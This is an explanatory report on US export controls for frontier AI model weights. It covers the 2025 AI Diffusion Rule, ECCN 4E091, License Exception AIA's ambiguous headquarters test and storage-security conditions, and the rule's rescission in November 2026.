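# License exceptions for AI model weights in allied countries and the "headquartered in" test

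## Export licenses, license exceptions and the control on model weights

Under United States export-control rules, a license exception lets a company that meets stated conditions send a controlled item abroad without applying for a license. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, wrote an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. AIA favored companies headquartered in a short list of allied countries.

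As of December 2026, the control on model weights no longer exists, so exporters no longer need a license exception from it. BIS never enforced the control, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed model weights from the list of controlled items, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government still has other ways to restrict a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models to any foreign person, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) describes an unpublished federal framework that works as a de facto licensing system for models, and lists whether developers may share models with foreign governments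 as an open question. The rules for AI chips and data centers also still include tests of where a company is headquartered.

### What counts as an export

The export rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport takes the item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within a single foreign country.

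US jurisdiction still applies to an item after it leaves the country. If a California company uploads model weights to a server that an Irish company runs in Dublin, the upload is an export. If the Irish company then copies the file to a server in Japan, that is a reexport, and if it gives a copy to a second firm in Dublin, that is an in-country transfer. Under the January 2025 rule, each of these steps needed a license or a license exception.

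An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national who is not a permanent resident, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the matching event abroad a deemed reexport. AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a license requirement on weights could have applied to sharing them with the laboratories' own staff. In the regulatory text of the rule, BIS (2025) avoided this by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any company if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) was headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country. That paragraph of the rule set no condition on the employee's nationality.

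The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was much broader. It covered foreign persons inside and outside the United States, and it affected customers who used the models over the network and never held the weights. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time and switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

### Requirements, licenses, exceptions and review policies

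A license requirement is a default rule that an item may not go to a particular destination without permission. It applies to items under a given entry on the Commerce Control List, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for model weights was ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software.

To get an export license, an exporter applies to BIS, naming the item and the parties, and BIS decides whether to grant it. A license exception lets the exporter proceed without applying if the transaction meets certain conditions. The exporter judges for itself whether it does, and if it wrongly concludes that the recipient qualifies, it has exported without the license it needed.

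A review policy describes how BIS will approach license applications. Under a presumption of approval BIS expects to grant the license, under a presumption of denial it expects to refuse, and under case-by-case review it has no presumption either way. An applicant can try to overcome a presumption of denial, but few companies will plan a business around doing so. BIS can change the review policy without changing the license requirement. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters of those chips still had to apply for a license, but their chances of getting one had improved.

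The January 2025 rule required a license to export model weights to any destination, including close allies. License Exception AIA lifted that requirement for recipients that passed a headquarters test and stored the weights securely. BIS set a presumption of denial for license applications involving end users with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, outside the listed countries.

For model weights, the text of that last provision contains a presumption of denial for companies based outside the listed countries and states no presumption for companies based in them. Two summaries by lawyers differ from each other, and neither fully matches the text. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes a presumption of denial for license applications in general, while an article in the National Law Review describes a presumption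 of approval for the allied countries and denial everywhere else. The presumption of approval for those countries appears in the paragraph on chips. A German company that did not meet the exception's storage conditions could have applied for a license, but the text did not indicate whether BIS was likely to approve it.

### Country groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and most rules refer to the groups instead of naming countries. Group A contains members of the international export-control arrangements, with the closest partners in A:5 and a second tier in A:6. Group D contains countries of concern, with subgroups that include D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo). China is in D:5, and for export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in D:5, so BIS usually writes "Macau or Country Group D:5". A country can be in both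 an A group and a D group, so the rules often cover D:1, D:4 and D:5 but exclude any destination that is also in A:5 or A:6.

For the weights exception, BIS defined allies with a new, shorter list instead of any of these groups. The list is in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR and contains the United States and eighteen foreign destinations. In this report, "listed country" means a destination on that list.

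A company can avoid controls based on country groups by opening an office in a less restricted country. The preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. BIS had already responded in 2023 by requiring licenses for chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the companies took delivery. The 2025 rule also applied a headquarters test to model weights, but used it to make companies headquartered in certain allied countries eligible for a license exception.

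### Why copied weights differ from shipped goods

Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs improve. BIS explained that developers often document a model's architecture and supporting code publicly, and that a competitor may find it much easier to reverse engineer these than to train a new set of weights. The expensive part of a frontier model is therefore its weights, which are stored in a file, and a thief who copies that file gets the result of the training without paying for it.

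Export controls were developed for physical goods, and they depend heavily on counting, as the same rule's treatment of AI chips shows. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power that it can add up over a shipment, a data center or a country. One exception allowed a single recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Most countries had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. License applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on it. The transition terms were also written for physical shipments, and let goods aboard a carrier on 15 May 2025 complete their journey under the old rules.

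None of this applies to weights. The rule had no quota for them, and a quota would have achieved little, because the holder of one copy can make as many more as it likes. Copies cross borders over a network without passing through customs. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and the owner cannot get the copies back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot get back models they release openly, and that users can defeat the built-in safeguards by further training. Both problems apply equally to a stolen copy of a closed model.

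If chips exported under license are diverted, an agency that catches the pattern can stop the next shipment, but once model weights have been diverted, stopping later exports may not help. BIS accepted that this risk existed even with a vetted recipient in an allied country that had strong export controls of its own. It still created a license exception rather than keep weights in the United States, because US developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also expected foreign companies to find uses for advanced models that American companies would miss.

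The control applied to possession of the weights and did not cover remote use of a model. In its conditions for approved data centers, BIS stated that operators could keep offering access to models through a programming interface, where the customer sends questions and receives answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more "operations", as quoted in a law-firm summary on JD Supra. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that parameters meant any value learned in training, such as weights and biases. Operations meant the mathematical operations of training. The count included the first large training run and any later training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into phases. Later training included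 fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller body of data.

Two exclusions narrowed the entry. It left out published weights, meaning weights that anyone may obtain and pass on. It also left out closed models that were no better than what was already public. Note 2 to the entry excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, as judged by widely used benchmarks. Write N for the operations used to train a closed model, and P for the operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. BIS controlled the closed model's weights only if

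N ≥ 10^26 and N ≥ P.

The effective threshold was the larger of 10^26 and P, so it could rise without any action by BIS. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes this as letting the scale "float upwards". For example, the weights of a closed model with N = 3 × 10^26 would be controlled when P is 10^26. If another company then published a model so capable that matching it would take 5 × 10^26 operations, the entry would immediately stop covering the closed model.

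A developer can look up N in its own records, but P is an estimate of what it would take to build a rival's model, based on benchmark scores. BIS said the comparison used an "aggregate" of benchmarks in one paragraph and an "average" in another. Developers could classify their own models, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a ruling. The entry also used the number of training operations as a proxy for capability, so an equally capable model trained with a tenth of the operations might not have been covered.

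The entry excluded published models and weights derived from them, except for some derived models that had undergone further training. Modified versions of a controlled closed model remained controlled. For weights produced abroad, BIS specified that the entry included versions altered by fine-tuning or by quantization, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to make the file smaller. Without that note, a company could have compressed a controlled model slightly and called the result a new item. BIS did allow approved data-center operators to fine-tune controlled models outside the listed countries, provided the extra training took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original.

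### Weights trained outside the United States

A control limited to US territory would not have covered a model trained in Paris or Singapore, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule. Such a rule brings an item made abroad under US jurisdiction because its maker used American technology or equipment. The new rule for weights, paragraph (l) of section 734.9, applied if the weights fell under 4E091 and were the product of a plant outside the United States that was itself, or had as a major component, advanced computing equipment subject to the EAR. The "plant" here is a data center, and the equipment is its AI chips. The rule applied to all destinations.

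The chips could be made outside the United States. A neighboring paragraph, (h), already brought advanced chips made abroad under the EAR if their makers had relied on certain US technology, software or tools, and the 2025 rule extended it to chips going anywhere. The use of American design software or factory equipment therefore brought a chip under the EAR, which in turn brought in the weights of models trained on it. A French company that trained a closed model above the threshold in France, on chips fabricated in Taiwan, would have needed a US license or a license exception to send the weights to Brazil or to give them to another company in France.

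BIS also addressed foreign customers who rented computers from American cloud providers, by adding a "red flag" to its guidance on warning signs that exporters should look into. A provider that helped to train a controlled model for a company based outside the listed countries was to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider was to apply for a license or tell the customer of its duty to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding and abetting a violation. BIS's stated reason was the "digital nature" of weights, since a customer can download them once training is finished.

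### Why published weights were left out

The EAR already did not apply to published technology and software, so National Law Review treats 4E091's exclusion of open-weight models as following from the general scheme. BIS also stated that none of its conditions for data centers should prevent anyone from publishing weights intentionally. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also had a policy reason for leaving open-weight models uncontrolled, namely their smaller computational size.

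The practical reason, Khawam wrote in September 2026, is that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. He thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A license requirement relies on an exporter who knows the recipient and can refuse to send the weights. After publication, no one can play that role because anyone can get the file from anyone else who has it.

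Because of the exclusion, a US company could publish the weights of its best model for the whole world, including China, without a license, but needed one to give the same model to a single firm in Brazil while keeping it closed. BIS would review that license application with a presumption of denial. Publication would also have raised P, releasing from control every closed model trained with less compute than P. The rule relied on commercial interest to prevent this, since a company that has paid for the largest training runs usually wants to sell access to the resulting model. That was a reasonable assumption about the leading American developers in January 2025, but nothing in the regulation required them to keep their weights closed.

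### From publication to removal

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and published it in the Federal Register two days later as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Most people call it the AI Diffusion Rule. It took legal effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and the main security conditions for storing weights did not apply until 15 January 2026. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), companies that were ready could use the new license exceptions immediately. They had little reason to hurry, because nobody needed an exception for weights until 15 May.

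On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration's BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Chip companies, AI companies and allied governments had objected to the rule. The rescission took eighteen months, during which the rule's text, including AIA and 4E091, stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

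On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was a "rule" that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The GAO decision could not make BIS enforce anything, and Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected its practical impact to be limited.

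In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS set a limit on its non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule. It was still enforcing the license requirement for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, because that requirement dated from 2023 and the rule had only moved it to another section. There was no control on model weights before the 2025 rule, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the control on weights remained in the regulations but was no longer enforced.

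BIS formally ended the control on model weights with an interim final rule, released in mid-November 2026 and effective 19 November. The rule is mainly about remote access to chips. The announcement (BIS, 2026) uses "super intelligence (SI)", the term US agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order that year, and does not mention weights. Morrison Foerster lists the deletion of 4E091, the entry for model weights, and the removal of several license exceptions among the provisions that rescind most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS kept the worldwide reach of paragraph (h), so a chip made abroad with American technology is still subject to the EAR wherever it goes, but weights trained on it no longer have an entry on the control list.

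## How License Exception AIA decided who could receive weights

License Exception AIA (15 CFR 740.27) covered advanced chips and model weights, with a separate test for each. A recipient of chips had to be located in a listed country, but a recipient of weights could be almost anywhere, as long as it met a headquarters requirement and kept the weights in a secure facility. BIS worded the headquarters requirement so loosely that, read literally, a subsidiary of a Chinese company could have met it.

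The AIA section is no longer in the regulations. *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations, shows that it was still there in August 2026. In November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formally rescinded the regulations that had implemented the AI Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule had created three license exceptions: AIA, one for chip manufacturing and one for small quantities of chips. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed more than one license exception and kept the one for manufacturing, which means AIA was removed.

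### The chip test and the weights test

Paragraph (a) of the section authorized exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips, with their related software and technology, to entities located in a listed country. An entity did not qualify if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. A company in Canada, for example, could not receive chips under AIA if its ultimate parent was headquartered in an unlisted country.

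BIS amended the section on 16 January 2025, the day after publishing it, so that several categories of chip qualified only if an approved or authorized designer had designed them. BIS did not change the provisions on weights.

Those provisions were in paragraph (a)(3), titled "Additional authorization for AI model weights". The paragraph authorized transfers to entities "headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in the destinations listed". The entity obtaining the weights could itself be located in an unlisted country, as long as it was outside Macau and Country Group D:5. The weights also had to be in a facility that met certain security standards.

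The difference in location follows from BIS's general strategy. BIS wanted the large chip clusters that can train advanced models to be built in countries with a low risk of diversion, but it would let companies store weights more widely if the storage was secure enough.

The tests can be written compactly. Let H mean that the recipient's own headquarters is in a listed country, P that its ultimate parent's headquarters is, and L that the recipient itself is located in one. For a company with no parent above it, H and P are the same. Read literally, the section required:

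- for chips: L and H and P
- for weights: (H or P), a location outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and secure storage

### Whether a recipient needed one headquarters or both

The "or" in the weights test matters only when either a company or its ultimate parent, but not both, is headquartered in an eligible country. On a literal reading, a French subsidiary of an Emirati company could have received weights under AIA because of its own headquarters, and a subsidiary headquartered in Malaysia and owned by a US company could have received them because of its parent's.

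Law firms' summaries of the rule did not settle the point. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* repeats the "or" from the regulation. Skadden's *US Commerce Dept. Rule Expands Licensing Requirements for AI-Related Materials* (2025) describes the eligible recipients simply as entities headquartered in the listed countries.

In the preamble, the explanation published with the rule, BIS contradicted the literal reading. It first described the permission for weights in the same loose terms as the regulation, but then added that exporters could not use AIA to send weights to an entity if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. This is the disqualification from the chip test, and BIS applied it to 4E091 by name. A recipient of weights therefore needed both H and P.

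The license review policy supports the same conclusion. Under section 742.6(b)(14), BIS would presume denial if either the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed countries. On the literal reading of AIA, the French subsidiary of an Emirati company could have received weights without a license, even though BIS would have presumed denial if someone had applied for one. That would be strange, because license exceptions normally cover transactions that the agency would be willing to approve.

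Section 740.2, which sets general limits on all license exceptions, would not have closed the gap in paragraph (a)(3). It barred most exceptions for chips and weights going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, other than those also in A:5 or A:6. It also barred them for any company, wherever located, with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS then exempted AIA from the bar for weights going to entities headquartered in a listed country and located outside Macau and D:5. This exemption does not mention the ultimate parent, so an Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company fits its wording if the subsidiary is headquartered in Ireland.

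Section 740.2 was stricter than paragraph (a)(3) for a company whose parent was headquartered in an eligible country but which was not headquartered in one itself. For example, a US company might own a subsidiary that was both located and headquartered in a D:4 country outside A:5 and A:6. The subsidiary met the literal terms of paragraph (a)(3), but the exemption in section 740.2 did not cover it, so the general bar applied. AIA therefore could not be used for that subsidiary, even if every "or" was read literally.

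The best argument for the literal reading is that BIS knew how to write a double requirement. It had done so in the opening sentence of the same section, and lawyers usually presume that a change of wording signals a change of meaning. The presumption is weak here because the drafting is careless in other places:

- Paragraph (c) of the section refers to a notification "described in (b)(4)", and there is no paragraph (b)(4).
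- The foreign direct product rule for weights directs readers to the review policy for chips.
- The preamble gives section 742.6(a)(12) as the source of a policy that is in (b)(14).
- Paragraph (a)(3) "also" authorizes transfers of weights, as if an earlier sentence had already authorized some, but the opening sentence covers only chips and their software and technology.

The opening sentence contains one hint that supports the double requirement. It describes the authorization for weights as "subject to additional conditions", which suggests that the conditions already stated in that sentence still applied.

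BIS may have introduced the "or" by reusing a phrase from its chip rules, which since 2023 had restricted companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent headquartered in, Macau or a D:5 country. The "or" works in a restriction because either fact should keep a company out, but in a permission it lets a company qualify if either its own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in an allowed country. The review policy for chips had this problem too. BIS set a presumption of denial for any company with an ultimate parent in a D:5 country and a presumption of approval for applications to send chips to a listed country, so an application for the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company fell under both.

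The reading that required both headquarters is therefore the better one. BIS stated it expressly in the preamble, and no other reading fits the review policy for weights. Some doubt remains because a preamble explains a regulation but is not part of it, and because BIS never enforced the rule, so no case tested the wording.

The double requirement also conflicted with BIS's aim of letting American developers store models abroad. A US company that ran a Malaysian data center through a locally headquartered subsidiary would have failed the test, because the subsidiary's parent was headquartered in an eligible country but the subsidiary was not. BIS could have avoided both this problem and that of the Irish subsidiary by considering only where the company at the top of the ownership chain was headquartered.

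### The security conditions on storage

Paragraph (a)(3) required a recipient that met the headquarters test to also store the weights in a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that supplement as guidelines for validated end users, which are data-center operators that it approves by name. AIA applied those three of the supplement's nineteen paragraphs to any facility holding weights, whether or not BIS had approved its operator.

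For baseline security, paragraph 14 required the facility to comply with NIST 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for its own use, and High is its most demanding level. BIS added nine controls from the same catalog. Operators had to give weights the top rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to install hardware and software that could detect and defeat tampering.

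The facility's core server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol around the clock or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time, and it had to meet parts of a Defense Department building standard. Each year an outside assessor had to attest that the facility complied with the NIST requirements, and the operator had to make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor needed FedRAMP accreditation and had to have already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. A Japanese or German company with no US government business would probably have had none of this in place.

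Paragraph 15 dealt with risks specific to AI. It required operators to follow published guidance from the US National Security Agency and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keep logs of how people used the models, and store weights on devices that no other organization used, which ruled out ordinary shared cloud storage.

The paragraph also limited how fast data could leave through any interface that might give someone direct or indirect access to the weights. The operator had to work out the output rate each interface needed for legitimate use and cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed programming interface.

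The six-month rule amounts to a threshold on connection speed. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so for weights of S bytes, the stricter requirement applied to any interface that could carry S ÷ 15.8 million bytes per second or more. For a one-terabyte file (a trillion bytes), the threshold is about 63,000 bytes per second, or half a megabit per second. A home broadband connection is many times faster, so in practice the requirement covered almost any normal network connection to the machines that held the weights. A larger model would have had a higher threshold because a bigger file takes longer to steal.

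Paragraph 18 required the operator to have a program for detecting insider threats and a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. The operator had to check anyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists. It also had to exclude people who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a party on the sanctions lists or the Entity List, BIS's own list of restricted companies. Former employees of other companies headquartered in those places were not excluded, but the operator had to look into any continuing ties or obligations. An engineer in Dublin who had worked for a Shanghai software company would therefore have needed extra vetting.

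In one part of the preamble, BIS described secure storage as a safeguard for destinations with a heightened risk of diversion. Paragraph (a)(3) made no such distinction, so a company in London had to meet the same standards as one in Singapore. The storage paragraphs also had a later compliance date. If BIS had enforced the rule on schedule, a recipient could have qualified by its headquarters and location alone for the first eight months.

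Approved data-center operators had to meet several conditions that AIA did not impose on companies receiving weights. Under paragraph 13 of the supplement, the Bureau of Industry and Security would examine whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owned, controlled or influenced an operator. Paragraph 2 excluded operators with ties to certain military and intelligence users, and paragraph 3 required operators to report most investments from D:5 countries. AIA's only ownership test was where the recipient's ultimate parent had its headquarters.

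### Paperwork that applied to chips but not to weights

Before using AIA for chips, an exporter had to tell the "ultimate consignee", the entity that would own the items, which control-list entry covered them. It also had to obtain a one-time signed certification from each consignee. With every shipment, it had to notify the consignee in writing that it was relying on AIA.

In the certification, the consignee promised not to pass the chips to prohibited users or uses, or transfer them to any entity located, headquartered or ultimately owned outside the listed countries. It also promised not to let such an entity use the chips remotely to train a model covered by 4E091. The exporter had to send the certification to BIS if the consignee was receiving chips with a cumulative TPP of 253 million, which is about 16,000 advanced chips at the White House's rate of conversion.

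The certification and reporting duties did not apply to weights, because BIS limited both to hardware. It is unclear whether exporters had to give recipients of weights the control-list number. The heading of paragraph (b), which contained that duty, limited it to chips and their software and technology. But the preamble includes 4E091, the entry for weights, among the items whose number exporters had to provide, and the paragraph's definition of an ultimate consignee covers an owner of weights. A careful exporter would therefore have provided the number.

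The recipient of weights therefore signed nothing, and the exporter did not have to tell BIS that it had sent them. The recipient still needed a license or exception to pass the weights on, since that would have been a new reexport or in-country transfer. But signing a certification would also have made the foreign company aware that US law restricted what it had received, and left a record that it knew.

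BIS did have some information. It required companies to keep records under AIA, and it could see the yearly attestation for a storage facility. The attestation described the facility's security but did not have to identify the models stored there or the companies that had supplied them. BIS would have received a certification from a buyer of 16,000 chips, but might not have learned that the weights of a model trained on those chips had gone abroad. This seems inconsistent with its judgment, in the preamble, that the potential risks from even one diversion of weights were extreme.

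### What happened when a recipient failed

If a recipient failed, the exporter had to apply for a license, since BIS described AIA as the only license exception available for 4E091.

A company with inadequate storage could qualify by improving the facility or moving the weights to a better one, but a company disqualified by its ultimate parent could do little short of changing its owner. An exporter sending weights to such a company would have faced the presumption of denial in section 742.6(b)(14).

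The preamble is inconsistent about other applications. In one passage, BIS said it would presume denial for "every license application" involving these weights, so that each received the same scrutiny. On the next page, it described a presumption of approval for listed destinations and denial for all others. The regulation matches neither passage. These discrepancies probably explain why law firms disagreed about the review policy. ArentFox Schiff reports a presumption of approval for the listed countries and for entities with a headquarters or an ultimate parent there. That reading extends the ambiguous "or" to the review policy.

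Under the rule, chip licenses were generally valid for one year. BIS did not apply that shorter term to weights, so a license for weights would have lasted the usual four years. A recipient without a license could still use the model over a network.

### Six recipients

The table shows how the tests apply to six recipients of weights covered by 4E091, assuming that the storage conditions are met and that each subsidiary is headquartered in the country where it operates. The Singapore site, the Malaysian operation and the Shanghai office are branches, not separate companies. The last column shows whether the same recipient could have received eligible chips under AIA, assuming the certification was in order.

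| Recipient | Own headquarters | Ultimate parent's headquarters | Weights, literal reading | Weights, BIS's stated reading | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British firm in London | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same firm's site in Singapore | United Kingdom | United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | United States | United States | Yes | Yes | No |
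| French subsidiary of an Emirati parent | France | United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | No |
| Irish subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Ireland | China | Yes | No | No |
| German firm's Shanghai office | Germany | Germany | No | No | No |

The British firm qualified in London under any interpretation, provided its facility was compliant. A small London company that kept its files on shared cloud servers would have failed the rule on dedicated devices.

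The firm could have received the weights at its Singapore site under AIA, but not the advanced chips to run them on. It would have needed a license or some other authorization for the chips. BIS would probably have granted a license, since it would have presumed approval for a company headquartered in a listed country.

The US cloud company qualified because its Malaysian operation was a branch of the American company. If it had put the same data center and staff into a subsidiary headquartered in Kuala Lumpur, the subsidiary would not have qualified under BIS's stated reading. Sending it the weights would have required a license, with a presumption of denial. A company planning to rely on AIA would therefore have had good reason to keep the weights within the parent company.

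The French subsidiary was in an allied country and subject to French law, and its parent was in a country outside D:5. BIS still interpreted the exception to exclude it, and an exporter sending it the weights would have faced the same presumption of denial as one sending them to the parent. The rule applied regardless of how independently a subsidiary operated.

Under a literal reading of the "or", a Chinese company could have obtained the weights of the most advanced American models without a license through an Irish subsidiary, provided that the subsidiary's Dublin office was a genuine headquarters and the storage was secure. This would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which was partly a response to Chinese companies' use of foreign subsidiaries to buy chips.

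The Shanghai office met the headquarters test but was ineligible for the exception because of its location. The German firm could have kept the weights in Frankfurt and let its Shanghai staff use the model over the network, but it would have needed a license to put a copy in Shanghai. The regulation stated no presumption for that application because the end user was headquartered in Germany. The preamble, however, based the presumption on destination, so under its version the application would have faced a presumption of denial.

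## What "headquartered in" and "ultimate parent" mean

BIS took the headquarters test in License Exception AIA from a chip rule it had issued in October 2023. It did not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent" in that rule's preamble or in the guidance it published two months later. The lack of definitions makes no difference when a company's owners, managers and registered office are all in one country, but when a company is spread across several countries, whether an exporter needs a license can depend on what the terms mean.

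### How the phrase entered the chip rules

Before October 2023, the license requirement for advanced AI chips depended on whether the chips were going to China or Macau. The rule changed that month partly because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) also cited public reporting that such companies were using data centers outside China that contained controlled chips. BIS was concerned that companies from China and other D:5 countries would set up servers abroad and keep training AI models there. It gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located in another country.

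BIS extended the license requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. For chips shipped anywhere else, it required a license if the exporter knew they were going to an entity "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," Macau or a D:5 country. So a Chinese company's data center in Germany needed a license for chips that a German competitor could buy without one.

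BIS used the same phrase in several other provisions of the rule:

- **License applications.** BIS would presume approval for chips going to a local company in the United Arab Emirates, which is in group D:4, but presume denial if the buyer was a Chinese company's subsidiary there.
- **Chips made abroad.** The foreign direct product rule for chips applied worldwide if a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country was a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser or end user.
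- **Work by Americans.** US persons needed a license for certain support to chip factories that belonged to such companies.
- **Orders placed with chip factories.** A factory was to treat an order from such a company as a red flag if the chip would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

Until the end of 2025, the rule also let companies located in restricted countries continue assembling, testing and distributing chips for customers elsewhere. BIS allowed this only if neither the company nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country.

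In its April 2024 corrections, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added "wherever located" to several references to companies from Macau and D:5 countries. This made clear that the limits on license exceptions also applied to those companies abroad. For example, an exporter sending certain less powerful chips to a Chinese company's office in France had to notify the bureau first, as it would for a shipment to China.

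The corrections also set out a new review policy for one group of license applications. BIS would presume approval for end users headquartered in the United States or a country in group A:5 or A:6, unless a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owned a majority of them. An Irish company with a Chinese majority owner would not get this presumption, even if it was genuinely headquartered in Dublin. Nine months later, BIS did not include this exclusion in AIA's paragraph on weights.

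This policy is some evidence of what "ultimate parent" means. BIS would presume denial for a company with a Chinese ultimate parent unless the company qualified for the presumption of approval or for case-by-case review. An Irish company could apparently have a Chinese ultimate parent and still qualify for the presumption of approval, as long as no Chinese company had majority ownership. One explanation is that a company can be an ultimate parent without owning a majority. Another is that BIS counted only direct owners, in which case a Chinese group could have avoided the exclusion by owning the Irish company through a Luxembourg holding company. BIS may not have considered either possibility.

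BIS still uses the phrase "headquartered in." In 2026 guidance, it confirmed that the 2023 license requirement covers every destination outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule shows BIS using the phrase both to restrict Chinese companies and to exempt American ones.

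### What BIS explained and what industry asked

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly explained the term in a reply to a comment about US persons, writing that "headquartered", as used in that month's two chip rules, "includes parent entities". The natural reading is that a Chinese company's subsidiary counts as headquartered in China even if its own managers work in Singapore. That reading would make the separate words about the ultimate parent redundant. The reply also does not specify which shareholder counts as a parent or how to locate the parent's headquarters.

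BIS limited the explanation to the 2023 rules. Even if it applied to a permission such as AIA, it would not settle whether a subsidiary's own headquarters and its ultimate parent's headquarters both had to be eligible, or only one of them.

In the preamble, BIS also asked the public how to define these companies. It asked whether exporters could get the information they needed to assess a foreign customer, and what other factors would help keep advanced computing away from companies based in Macau and D:5 countries. BIS had therefore put the test into force before settling on a definition.

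Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). Several answers concern hypothetical companies, such as one located in China but headquartered in the United States or an allied country. BIS stated where each company had its headquarters but did not explain how an exporter would find out.

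In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) asked BIS whether the term called for a simple, objective test, such as the place of incorporation, or a subjective "nexus" test with several parts, and whether BIS would publish an answer. The association's members account for more than 99 percent of the US chip industry by revenue, so its request is good evidence that exporters had no definition to work with at the time. When BIS corrected the rule that April, it repeated the term in the amended provisions without explaining it.

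Under the first option, an exporter can look up a customer in a company register. The second takes more work because the exporter has to weigh facts about managers, offices and owners, and two careful exporters could reach different conclusions about the same customer.

### Where a company has its headquarters

Courts and tax authorities have long had to decide where a company is based. Their tests serve other purposes and do not bind BIS, but they show what "headquartered" could mean.

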